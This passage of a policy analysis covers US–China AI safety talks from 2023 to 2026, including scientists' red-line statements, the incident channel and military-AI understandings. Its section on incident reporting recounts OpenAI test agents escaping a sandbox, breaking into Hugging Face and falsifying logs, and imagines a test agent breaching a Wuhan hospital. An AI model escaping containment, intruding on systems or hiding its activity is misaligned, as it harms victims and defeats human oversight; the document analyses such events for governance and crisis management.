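The English version of the statement and its official Chinese translation do not match exactly. The English says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which is probably a slip. The difference in how they define non-state actors may matter more. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation. A private contractor who hacks for a state could fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

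### Research priorities and joint work

Scientists can agree on what to study more easily than on what to forbid. In April 2025, researchers met in Singapore to agree on research priorities, which were published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025). Its lead authors include Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, and Ya-Qin Zhang, as well as Bengio, Russell and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. The *Singapore Consensus* begins with risk assessment, including tools that the Beijing red lines lack, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, ways to estimate the risk of losing control, and metrology, the science of measurement. It then turns to building trustworthy systems. No government has to change a law to take part in this research, so the agenda is easier to sign but also less of a commitment.

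A second edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), followed in July. Its participants came from Microsoft and from Tsinghua, Fudan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Ant Group and Huawei, which is a target of US export controls.

The largest shared text is the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the 2023 summit in Britain commissioned. For the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full control of the content. Its listed contributors include Yao, Zhang, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All three have signed IDAIS statements, so the report, the Singapore papers and IDAIS should not count as independent confirmations of one another. The report is also read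 in Beijing, where the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent state think tank, cited it in May 2026 to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue.

These projects summarise research that others have done, so their long lists of contributors are little evidence of how many experiments American and Chinese laboratories design and run together. The institutions for shared testing are also separate. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. A plan issued at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025 proposed shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, but named no government body to build them.

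Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that in May 2026 Xiao Qian still listed technical exchanges on safety evaluation among the things the two countries should start, and that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted them to exchange testing methods. These requests suggest that such exchanges were not yet routine. Contact has grown, however. Concordia AI, Tsinghua, Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment held a joint workshop on AI crises in Shanghai in July 2025, and in March 2026 Heide took a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua for a seminar, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

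### What became of the requests

After the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang, a founder of the IDAIS series, claimed that many governments, including China's, had used its statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), which quotes him, gives no example of such a regulation.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework most closely matches the scientists' proposals, using both red lines and early-warning indicators. Its researchers signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, so they knew the proposals. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had suggested yellow and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing meeting but two months before the Venice group adopted early-warning thresholds. The laboratory and the dialogues may have influenced each other, and Western developers had also published similar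 frameworks.

Chinese companies have made promises that overlap with the requests. Seventeen signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025. The companies promise safety teams, testing and some transparency, and in the revised version they also promise to assess misuse in high-risk settings and take part in international dialogues. CAICT, which promotes the commitments, employs two signatories of the Shanghai statement. However, the text does not define the frontier risks that companies should prevent, and Concordia AI finds the companies' disclosures fairly generic. The commitments also have no rule for stopping a model that crosses a set limit.

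The language of Chinese government policy on AI safety has changed more than the obligations it imposes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the 2025 revision of China's AI safety framework had added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework is not binding, though it may point to future standards. In a speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, quoted by MIRI, Xi said that countries must refine measures "to forestall loss of control" and called for early-warning and emergency response systems. The Chair's Statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), the conference's closing document, repeats the call and adds that frontier AI may threaten critical infrastructure.

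All of this is compatible with influence from IDAIS, but Chinese leaders had other advisers. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, said publicly that July that a system in charge of its own training might escape human control. He is not listed as a signatory of any of the first four statements. In a separate study, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association to a group of Chinese "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and treats the founding as proof that such ideas can spread between political systems. Carnegie's president signed the Venice statement, so Carnegie is not a neutral judge, but its explanation is plausible. If it is right, the statements helped mainly by giving people inside China respected foreign and Chinese names to cite.

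Two of the scientists' requests resemble topics the governments later discussed. The Venice group wanted national authorities to report incidents to each other, and in September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The London group warned about non-state actors in April 2026, and a month later Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from them. The timing suggests that the scientists may have influenced the governments, but both governments had also seen that the spring's new models were much better at hacking, and could tell for themselves that criminals would want one.

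Other requests have not been met. No government or major developer has adopted the one-third share for safety. The scientists repeated the figure in Beijing, weakened it in Venice to "a significant fraction" of research spending, and mentioned no share in the London text. No country makes access to its market depend on an international audit of another's AI rules, and no international body can enforce a red line. In September 2025, campaigners took up the idea of red lines with a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments at the UN for enforceable limits. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), by The Future Society, one of the groups behind the call, extends the discussion to autonomous weapons and human rights. The broader scope widens support but also brings in subjects on which Washington and Beijing disagree.

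### Who signs, and who decides

An obvious criticism is that the signatories do not represent the people who set policy. No one on the first four lists gives a US government department, OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek as their affiliation. Most of them are professors or staff of safety organisations. People who already worry about extreme risks are also more likely to be invited, so "remarkable agreement" among those present is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

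The organisers' answer is in the format of the meetings, where scientists draft the statement first and then present it to people with more authority. In Venice these included former heads of state, and in Beijing and Shanghai they were senior Chinese officials and company executives. During his 2025 visit Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. This is a reasonable defence of the dialogues as advice, since advisers aren't expected to be a representative sample.

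The scientists' dialogues have a more direct route to the Chinese government than to the American one. The organisers' accounts describe two sessions with senior Chinese officials and none with serving American ones. Several Chinese signatories work at institutions that test models or draft standards for the state, while most of the Americans have to persuade Washington from outside. The statements may therefore be a better guide to what China could incorporate into its policy than to what an American administration would accept.

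Dong Ting, a scholar at Xiao's centre in Beijing, has a different complaint. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) describes scientists and policymakers nodding gravely at Hinton's Shanghai speech, and argues that the apparent consensus "masks a profound paradox", since conference after conference has identified the same shared risks. Her remedy, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, would not require the two governments to trust each other first. Chinese and American scientists would work out together which capabilities to test, what evidence a developer should produce before release, and how outsiders could check it without seeing trade secrets.

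## Official talks between the two governments, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the scientists, the two governments could make binding commitments. But apart from texts that dozens of other countries also approved, their written agreements on AI over three years amount to a few sentences, the clearest of which concerns nuclear weapons.

### Bletchley and San Francisco, November 2023

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU took part, and neither the United States nor China controlled the agenda. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo represented the United States, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China. Both countries signed the summit's declaration, but it did not set up any talks between the two.

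The official talks on AI came out of Biden's meeting with Xi near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. Most of the attention went to restoring military contact and to the fentanyl trade. The two sides issued separate summaries rather than a joint statement. The White House's summary recorded a shared view that the governments should hold talks about the risks of advanced AI and ways to make it safer. It gave no date or agenda, and the first round took place six months later.

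### Geneva, May 2024

The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation at the Geneva talks on 14 May 2024, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs. They brought officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other delegation, with support from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator.

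Geopolitechs infers from the guest list that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. This fits what each side raised. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry, especially chip controls.

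The two sides also disagreed about who should write global rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role, with standards based on broad consensus. The United States did not endorse that and spoke instead of building "global consensus", without using the words "rules" or "standards".

The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. Each government published its own summary. The United States called the discussion "candid and constructive", China called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both said they were interested in continuing. They later agreed to hold a second round, but Biden left office before it took place.

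### Two UN resolutions and a nuclear statement

The governments did better at the United Nations, where they didn't have to negotiate with each other alone. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese draft on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both resolutions passed by consensus. Neither is binding, and both leave out military uses, the area where the two countries most need to understand each other. Co-sponsorship required little of either government, and it did not settle the argument from Geneva over how much authority the UN should have.

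Biden and Xi discussed military AI at their last meeting, on 16 November 2024 in Lima, during the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. The two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words in their published summaries. They also called for military AI to be developed prudently and responsibly, but did not specify what that would require.

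Geopolitechs describes the nuclear sentence as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. The text does not define "control", so it leaves open how far a president may rely on software that detects an attack, estimates its size and recommends a response within minutes. The leaders created no body to work out such questions, and Biden had two months left in office.

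### The gap of 2025

Trump's administration was lukewarm about restarting the AI talks after he returned to the White House in January 2025, Geopolitechs reports, though many people had expected him to restart them. The negotiations that touched on AI were about export controls on chips and access to computing power. The main agreement between the two countries that year was the trade truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October.

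The truce affected the AI talks indirectly by giving the US Treasury and Chinese economic officials a standing negotiation. When the two governments took up AI again in 2026, they added it to that negotiation.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the subject. On 19 May, after the visit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between the governments. He described its purpose broadly, as promoting both the development and governance of AI.

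The White House made no formal announcement at the time. The American account came from two television interviews, which Geopolitechs reproduces. Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less committed. Asked on Fox News whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he said "That could be", added that this was hard "when we are competing with each other", and then said he wanted some guardrails anyway.

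Trump and Bessent both linked the talks to the American lead. Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot" and that Xi had been surprised to hear how well it was doing, though only Trump has described Xi's reaction. Bessent said the Chinese were substantially behind but had a very advanced industry. He also stressed that everything American companies were doing on safety was voluntary, so Washington then had few domestic rules it could offer to match with Beijing's.

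### A first exchange inside the trade talks

Officials met to discuss AI four months later, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group, says that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the exchange. They discussed the technology's potential risks and public benefits, and agreed to create a channel for major incidents involving AI. Xinhua's report, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the wider consultations candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent was more positive in CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), but neither side had much reason to report difficulties days before their presidents met.

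China's Commerce Ministry announced the results on 24 September. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), its spokesman lists tariff reductions, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, then says that the two sides held their "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism. The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The ministry was describing a new process, which did not have the same membership as the Geneva talks and was not their promised second round.

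The exchange was also short. People close to the Chinese negotiating team told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account that belongs to Chinese state media, that time was very tight and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints the commentary in which the account reported this.

### Economic officials take over

Diplomats and national security staff led the Geneva talks in 2024, but by 2026 a Treasury secretary and a vice-premier for the economy were in charge. China made this change between May, when its Foreign Ministry announced the planned dialogue, and September, when its Commerce Ministry reported on the first exchange.

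Neither government has explained the change. A likely reason on the American side is that Bessent was already handling China. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, describes him as the lead American official for relations with the country. He Lifeng was Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks, so it made sense for him to take on the AI talks for China once Bessent was responsible for them.

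This arrangement has some advantages. Bessent and He have far more authority than the officials who went to Geneva, and they agreed on the incident channel in one weekend, whereas the 2024 delegations agreed on nothing specific. The two men also meet regularly about trade, so the AI talks can continue without separate trips.

But they are economic negotiators with a long list of other business, and neither runs an agency that tests models or commands weapons. Bessent is also directly involved in the chips dispute, since his department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule on remote access, as Mint reports. The Chinese had raised chips in Geneva too, but with officials whose colleagues set the policy, whereas now one of the negotiators heads a department that helped make it.

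### The September texts

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its record of what the leaders agreed in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the night of Friday, 25 September. The fact sheet deals with the economic relationship. Berkowitz (2026) reported the AI passages for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese wording below comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published on 26 September.

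| | American text, from Berkowitz | Chinese text, from Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |
| Scope | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
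| Term for the technology | The two sides agreed to say "super intelligence" or "SI" | No mention of such an agreement |

The two governments' passages on scope and on incidents are so similar that they probably come from one negotiated text, though each version uses a different noun. The scope, "risks and benefits", covers almost everything, so either side may raise chips, jobs or military drones without breaking the agreement. According to the Chinese text, the purpose is to "exchange views", which commits neither side to a result.

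The American and Chinese versions differ on timing by one preposition, so a meeting in October would have met the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments called it the "next" meeting, so both counted the exchange in the trade talks as the first.

It is unclear whether the two governments agreed on the name, since Chinese state media still wrote "artificial intelligence" in their reports of the November summit. The difference in wording is harmless unless Washington narrows its legal definition of SI, which would make the American text cover fewer systems than the Chinese one.

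Neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other.

### Two agendas for November

Chinese and American expectations for the next round overlapped only in part. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary set out three tasks, which amount to the most detailed agenda that either country's media published:

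- Classify and grade the risks. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a major risk, and on which behaviour by a model amounts to a serious loss of control.
- Settle the reporting rules. These would cover the incidents to report, the deadline, the information to share, and what happens when a country fails to report.
- Place AI governance in a broader framework of exchanges, in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard.

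The account drew on conversations with a former OpenAI engineer, a core participant in the track 2 talks, and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator. McNerney suggested that California could act first while the federal government moved slowly. People were described as more optimistic than they had been some months earlier, but state media have an interest in sounding hopeful before a summit, and a state senator cannot negotiate for the United States. Still, the proposal to penalise a failure to report goes further than anything in the September texts.

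Bessent gave the American version on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. As The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents, but not deadlines, penalties or other countries.

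Pre-release testing is the more ambitious item on his list, because it concerns what companies do with models that have not yet harmed anyone. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, argued that the two governments had agreed to talk about risk and should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An exchange of best practices is a weaker step, since each country can take part without changing anything.

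### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the second day of that year's APEC summit. Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, travelled with him. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue, but no report of the summit describes a new step on the dialogue or the channel. The result that drew attention concerned military AI, which the September texts had not covered.

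The Chinese and American accounts are hard to reconcile. Xinhua, quoted by Rediff, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This account describes a proposal by Xi, not a joint decision. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, Mint reports. At APEC he had called the technology "almost completely good" and said "we have to watch it". He has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. These remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should regulate its own companies, but he did not say which regulations he and Xi had in mind.

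The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called this one of the major achievements of the trip. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. The Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from volny.centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary does not contain it either. The ministry named no limits on military systems, and neither confirmed nor contradicted Bessent's claim.

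### Nuclear weapons in 2024, all military decisions in 2026

The 2026 understanding appears much broader than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording covers military action in general, and armed forces already use AI to recognise objects in drone footage, sort intelligence and assess threats.

Bessent's statements differ on how much broader the agreement is. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, quotes three versions from the same interview.

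First he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Read literally, this would rule out a warship's automatic defences, which can shoot at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could approve the shot. He then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would allow it to act alone in minor ones. Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could order an offensive, then let drones choose their own targets for a week, and still meet that condition because a human launched the operation.

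The Czech report raises the same problem of whether approval of the whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

In Lima the presidents affirmed human *control*, but Bessent spoke of human *involvement*, a weaker term that covers even a tired officer pressing a button to accept whatever the system recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the understanding. But he said that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said there is still a lack of concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a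 war. The track 2 exercise about Green-Land and Blue-Land was an attempt to create one.

The Lima statement is easier to invoke than the 2026 understanding because both governments published it. If an official from either country proposed automating part of a nuclear launch decision, a diplomat from the other could quote the text in response. For the 2026 understanding, the diplomat would have to quote a US Treasury secretary's remarks on a morning television show. A future US administration could say that he had spoken loosely, and the Chinese government could say that it never agreed to those words.

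The Lima statement, though written, isn't a treaty and has no means of verification, and two years later neither government has announced rules that put it into practice. Leaders can also reach an oral understanding before their ministries are ready to draft a written one. Bessent argued that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement between Xi and Trump. If he is right, the two sides should be able to write down the narrowest of his three sentences easily. Even a short written text would be better evidence that the two leaders meant the same thing than any further interview.

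### The round planned for 27 November

The next AI dialogue was due to follow about a week after Shenzhen. udn reported that both sides had confirmed the date as 27 November and were preparing the dialogue within the trade consultation mechanism. Their teams had been working on the agenda, topics and participants, in person and online. On 24 November, Caixin still described the round as due that month.

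There is no public confirmation that it took place, and nobody has published a list of participants or a result. The Free Press Journal's December report *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, calls the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism unclear. It also notes that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the APEC summit.

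The governments may still have held the round quietly, perhaps by video and with lower-ranking officials, since 27 November was the day after Thanksgiving and an awkward date for an American delegation to travel. But both governments publicised the September exchange within days. Silence after a second meeting would be a change, and would mean either that they had little to report or that they had begun to treat the talks as confidential. If the round did not happen, they missed the only deadline they had set themselves in writing.

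### Miami

Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In early December Trump said in Florida that Xi would come, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). But according to a Polish radio report, RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*, he told journalists only that China would be represented in some way, without giving the rank of its delegation.

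The reports ahead of the summit are about trade and do not mention any plans for AI. The Busan truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and Washington says that China has not kept its promise to ease the supply of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) also describes a new quarrel, in which three US agencies warned companies that they might lose assets in China for obeying American sanctions or export controls, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards. Since the AI dialogue is now part of the trade negotiations, Bessent and He will have to find time for it while they try to save the truce.

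## How a channel for AI incidents would work

The US proposed the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. Bessent presented it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it would accept. By the end of the week, both governments had announced the channel, each in a single sentence.

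Bessent gave a little more detail in his New York speech on 10 November, describing a direct line on which either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing the official text of the speech, says he limited this to incidents with each side's own models. The country whose company built the system would then be responsible for giving the warning, wherever the damage occurred. This rule would work well for a test agent that escapes from an American laboratory but poorly for open-weight models, because a gang in a third country could run a Chinese model without the developer or Beijing knowing.

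### The Hugging Face and Australian break-ins

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how long it can take to find out whose agents have broken in. OpenAI had given its models a hard test of hacking ability inside a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, they got out to look for help with the test and broke into Hugging Face to find it. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, says a Reuters report that VOA cites. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage give the dates:

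- 11–13 July: The agents attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
- 26 August: OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, publish their reports.

For a week after the attack ended, the company that ran the agents did not know that it was the source. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, and Beijing had asked on 17 July whether Americans were behind the attack, an honest official in Washington might have said no. Three days later that answer would have looked like a lie. A first message also could not have explained why the agents attacked. METR, which tests AI models, concluded only in August that they had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

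Australia said, some time after the event, that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect a US attack, but China would probably have suspected one from the start. A channel would need prompt news of an incident to calm a crisis. However, Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that some of the year's breaches came to light only months afterwards, and some only because the companies reported themselves.

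### Detection and reporting at home

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither country has a complete system.

No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling a regulator or meeting a deadline. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report breaches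 and hacks, but it can only make recommendations.

Some US states have their own laws. California's gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company could therefore report an escape within the legal deadline but long after Chinese investigators had decided who was to blame.

The US government is also poorly equipped to detect incidents itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. Yet Lee and Hedlin point out that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

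The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the US government, which may hear about an incident only if a company chooses to report it. The Cyberspace Administration has recently demanded controls on models' behaviour, ways to trace models, security testing and safeguards against loss of control. But it shares oversight with the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the science ministry and others, and China has no specialised central body for AI safety. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovene version of Lee and Hedlin's article, adds that some agencies lack technical capacity, while many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. The Chinese government can therefore order a company to explain an incident, but may not have the experts on hand to understand the explanation.

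### What would count as an incident

Neither government has defined "AI incident". The Straits Times reports that Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in comments to AFP whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

The analysts whom VOA interviewed gave different thresholds for using the channel. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on cases that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks an incident that affects nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of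 similar importance, should quickly reach both leaders.

Triolo's trigger would produce many messages, mostly about minor break-ins, and the office receiving them might stop paying attention. Chan's would produce few, but the first would often arrive after the damage was done. The proposals can be combined, with a routine written notice for unauthorised access, an urgent one for serious harm, and a call between leaders if nuclear systems are involved. Deliberate attacks are harder to cover, because a government that hacks on purpose will not report itself, and one that catches a criminal on its own territory may prefer to deal with him quietly.

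Yuyuan Tantian, the Chinese state-media account that called for reporting deadlines and penalties, wants incidents reported for learning as well as crisis management. In the commentary that 华尔街见闻 reprinted, it argues that without reports there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. This supports a low threshold for reporting, since small incidents are more common than large ones. But the proposed penalties could discourage reporting, because an official who has missed a deadline and expects his country to be penalized may decide not to report at all.

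### The message, the reply and what follows

The usual model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. They still operate around the clock and send short, formatted notifications about arms control agreements. Al-Sayed thinks a fixed format could make governments work out technical and organisational questions in advance. A form for AI incidents might record when the incident began, which network addresses the agent is using, which systems it has entered, whether it is still running, and who can stop it. Neither government has published such a form.

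Al-Sayed also points out that the model fits AI badly because the nuclear centres report what governments do with their own weapons, whereas private companies build frontier AI. She considers a channel pointless unless states also regulate those companies. That goes too far, because a warning that a company volunteers is still worth passing on, but she is right that without regulation the channel would depend on companies' goodwill. She also fears that talks between governments will draw attention away from developers' responsibility for their failures.

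No public rule covers replies either. A useful first reply would confirm that the message has arrived and that someone is checking it. A promise not to retaliate in the meantime would help more, but few duty officers could make one.

Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. The American staff would then come from outside the Treasury, which leads the dialogue. Nobody has announced who will staff the channel on either side. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They have not explained which channel they would use to report a malfunctioning weapon.

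Once the facts are clear, the developer has to shut the agent down, the victim has to close the security hole it used, and both have to preserve their logs. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent said future discussions could cover protocols for uncontrollable agents. In an honest exchange about an incident, however, the sender reveals what its model can do and which software flaw it exploited, and the victim reveals how its network is built. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect such information, and they have published nothing about that.

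### A test agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing whether its new AI agent can break into a copy of a hospital's records system. Someone has misconfigured the test network, so the agent can reach the internet. The agent finds a real hospital in Wuhan running the same software, treats it as part of the test and breaks into its system.

At two in the morning, staff at a hospital in Wuhan notice forty logins from the account of an administrator who is at home asleep. Somebody is copying patient records, and the appointment system has almost stopped. The hospital tells the authorities within hours, as Chinese rules on serious cybersecurity incidents require. Investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia. They find altered logs and an intruder working on dozens of machines at once, which suggests a large team.

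Nobody has demanded a ransom, so the intrusion does not look like ordinary crime. Some of the patients are army officers, whose medical records would interest a foreign intelligence service. The intrusion also resembles the work of state hackers, who rent servers, hide their traces and ask for no money. Beijing has publicly accused the US National Security Agency of hacking Chinese institutions before, so investigators would readily suspect the agency.

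The case becomes more dangerous if the hospital's network connects to a military one, or if the break-in happens during naval exercises near Taiwan. The reverse could also happen, with a Chinese agent breaking into an American network. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks.

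A useful message to Beijing would give specific details of the incident, since an assurance that the United States is not attacking would change little. The sender would name the company whose test agent has been in the hospital's network since 01:52 and list the addresses and accounts the agent is using. The sender would also report that the agent has entered a pharmacy server, which the hospital may not have checked, and that the company will cut the agent off at 06:30. The message would include an engineer's telephone number. Chinese investigators can test almost all of this. If they find traces on the pharmacy server and the traffic stops at 06:30, they know that the sender has accurate information and can reach whoever controls the agent.

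### Why Beijing should believe it

None of this proves the break-in was an accident. An American agency that had hacked the hospital on purpose would know the same addresses and could also stop at 06:30. If Chinese investigators were about to catch it, the agency could pass the attack off as a company's failed test.

How much the message should change Beijing's mind depends on how much more likely an innocent government is to send it than a guilty one. Suppose Beijing initially thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely, and expects such a message after 80% of accidents but only 20% of disguised attacks. The message should then lower its estimate of the probability of an attack from 50% to 20%. In a crisis, Beijing might start at 90%, and the same message would lower that only to about 69%. These figures are invented, but with any figures of this kind, a message that would reassure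 Beijing in a calm period may not be enough in a crisis, when it is most needed.

The message should therefore include things a guilty government would be reluctant to give. If a spy agency sent it before the hospital had noticed anything, the agency would give up its access. If the message identified the software flaw so that everyone could repair it, the agency would lose a tool it could use elsewhere. A public admission by the company would expose it to lawsuits and embarrassment, which few companies would accept as a favour to the government. A test plan that an outsider had dated and stored beforehand would also help, though a patient agency could prepare one.

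Each government would also have some reason to believe the other's reports if it had checked earlier reports of small incidents and found them accurate. Experts told VOA that an initial exchange of information about recent incidents would be enough to make the November talks worthwhile, and it would be a modest start to such a record. Christopher LaRoche, who raised the problem of how either side could show that no attack was under way, calls a hotline "a step in the right direction", which seems about right.

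### The record of earlier lines

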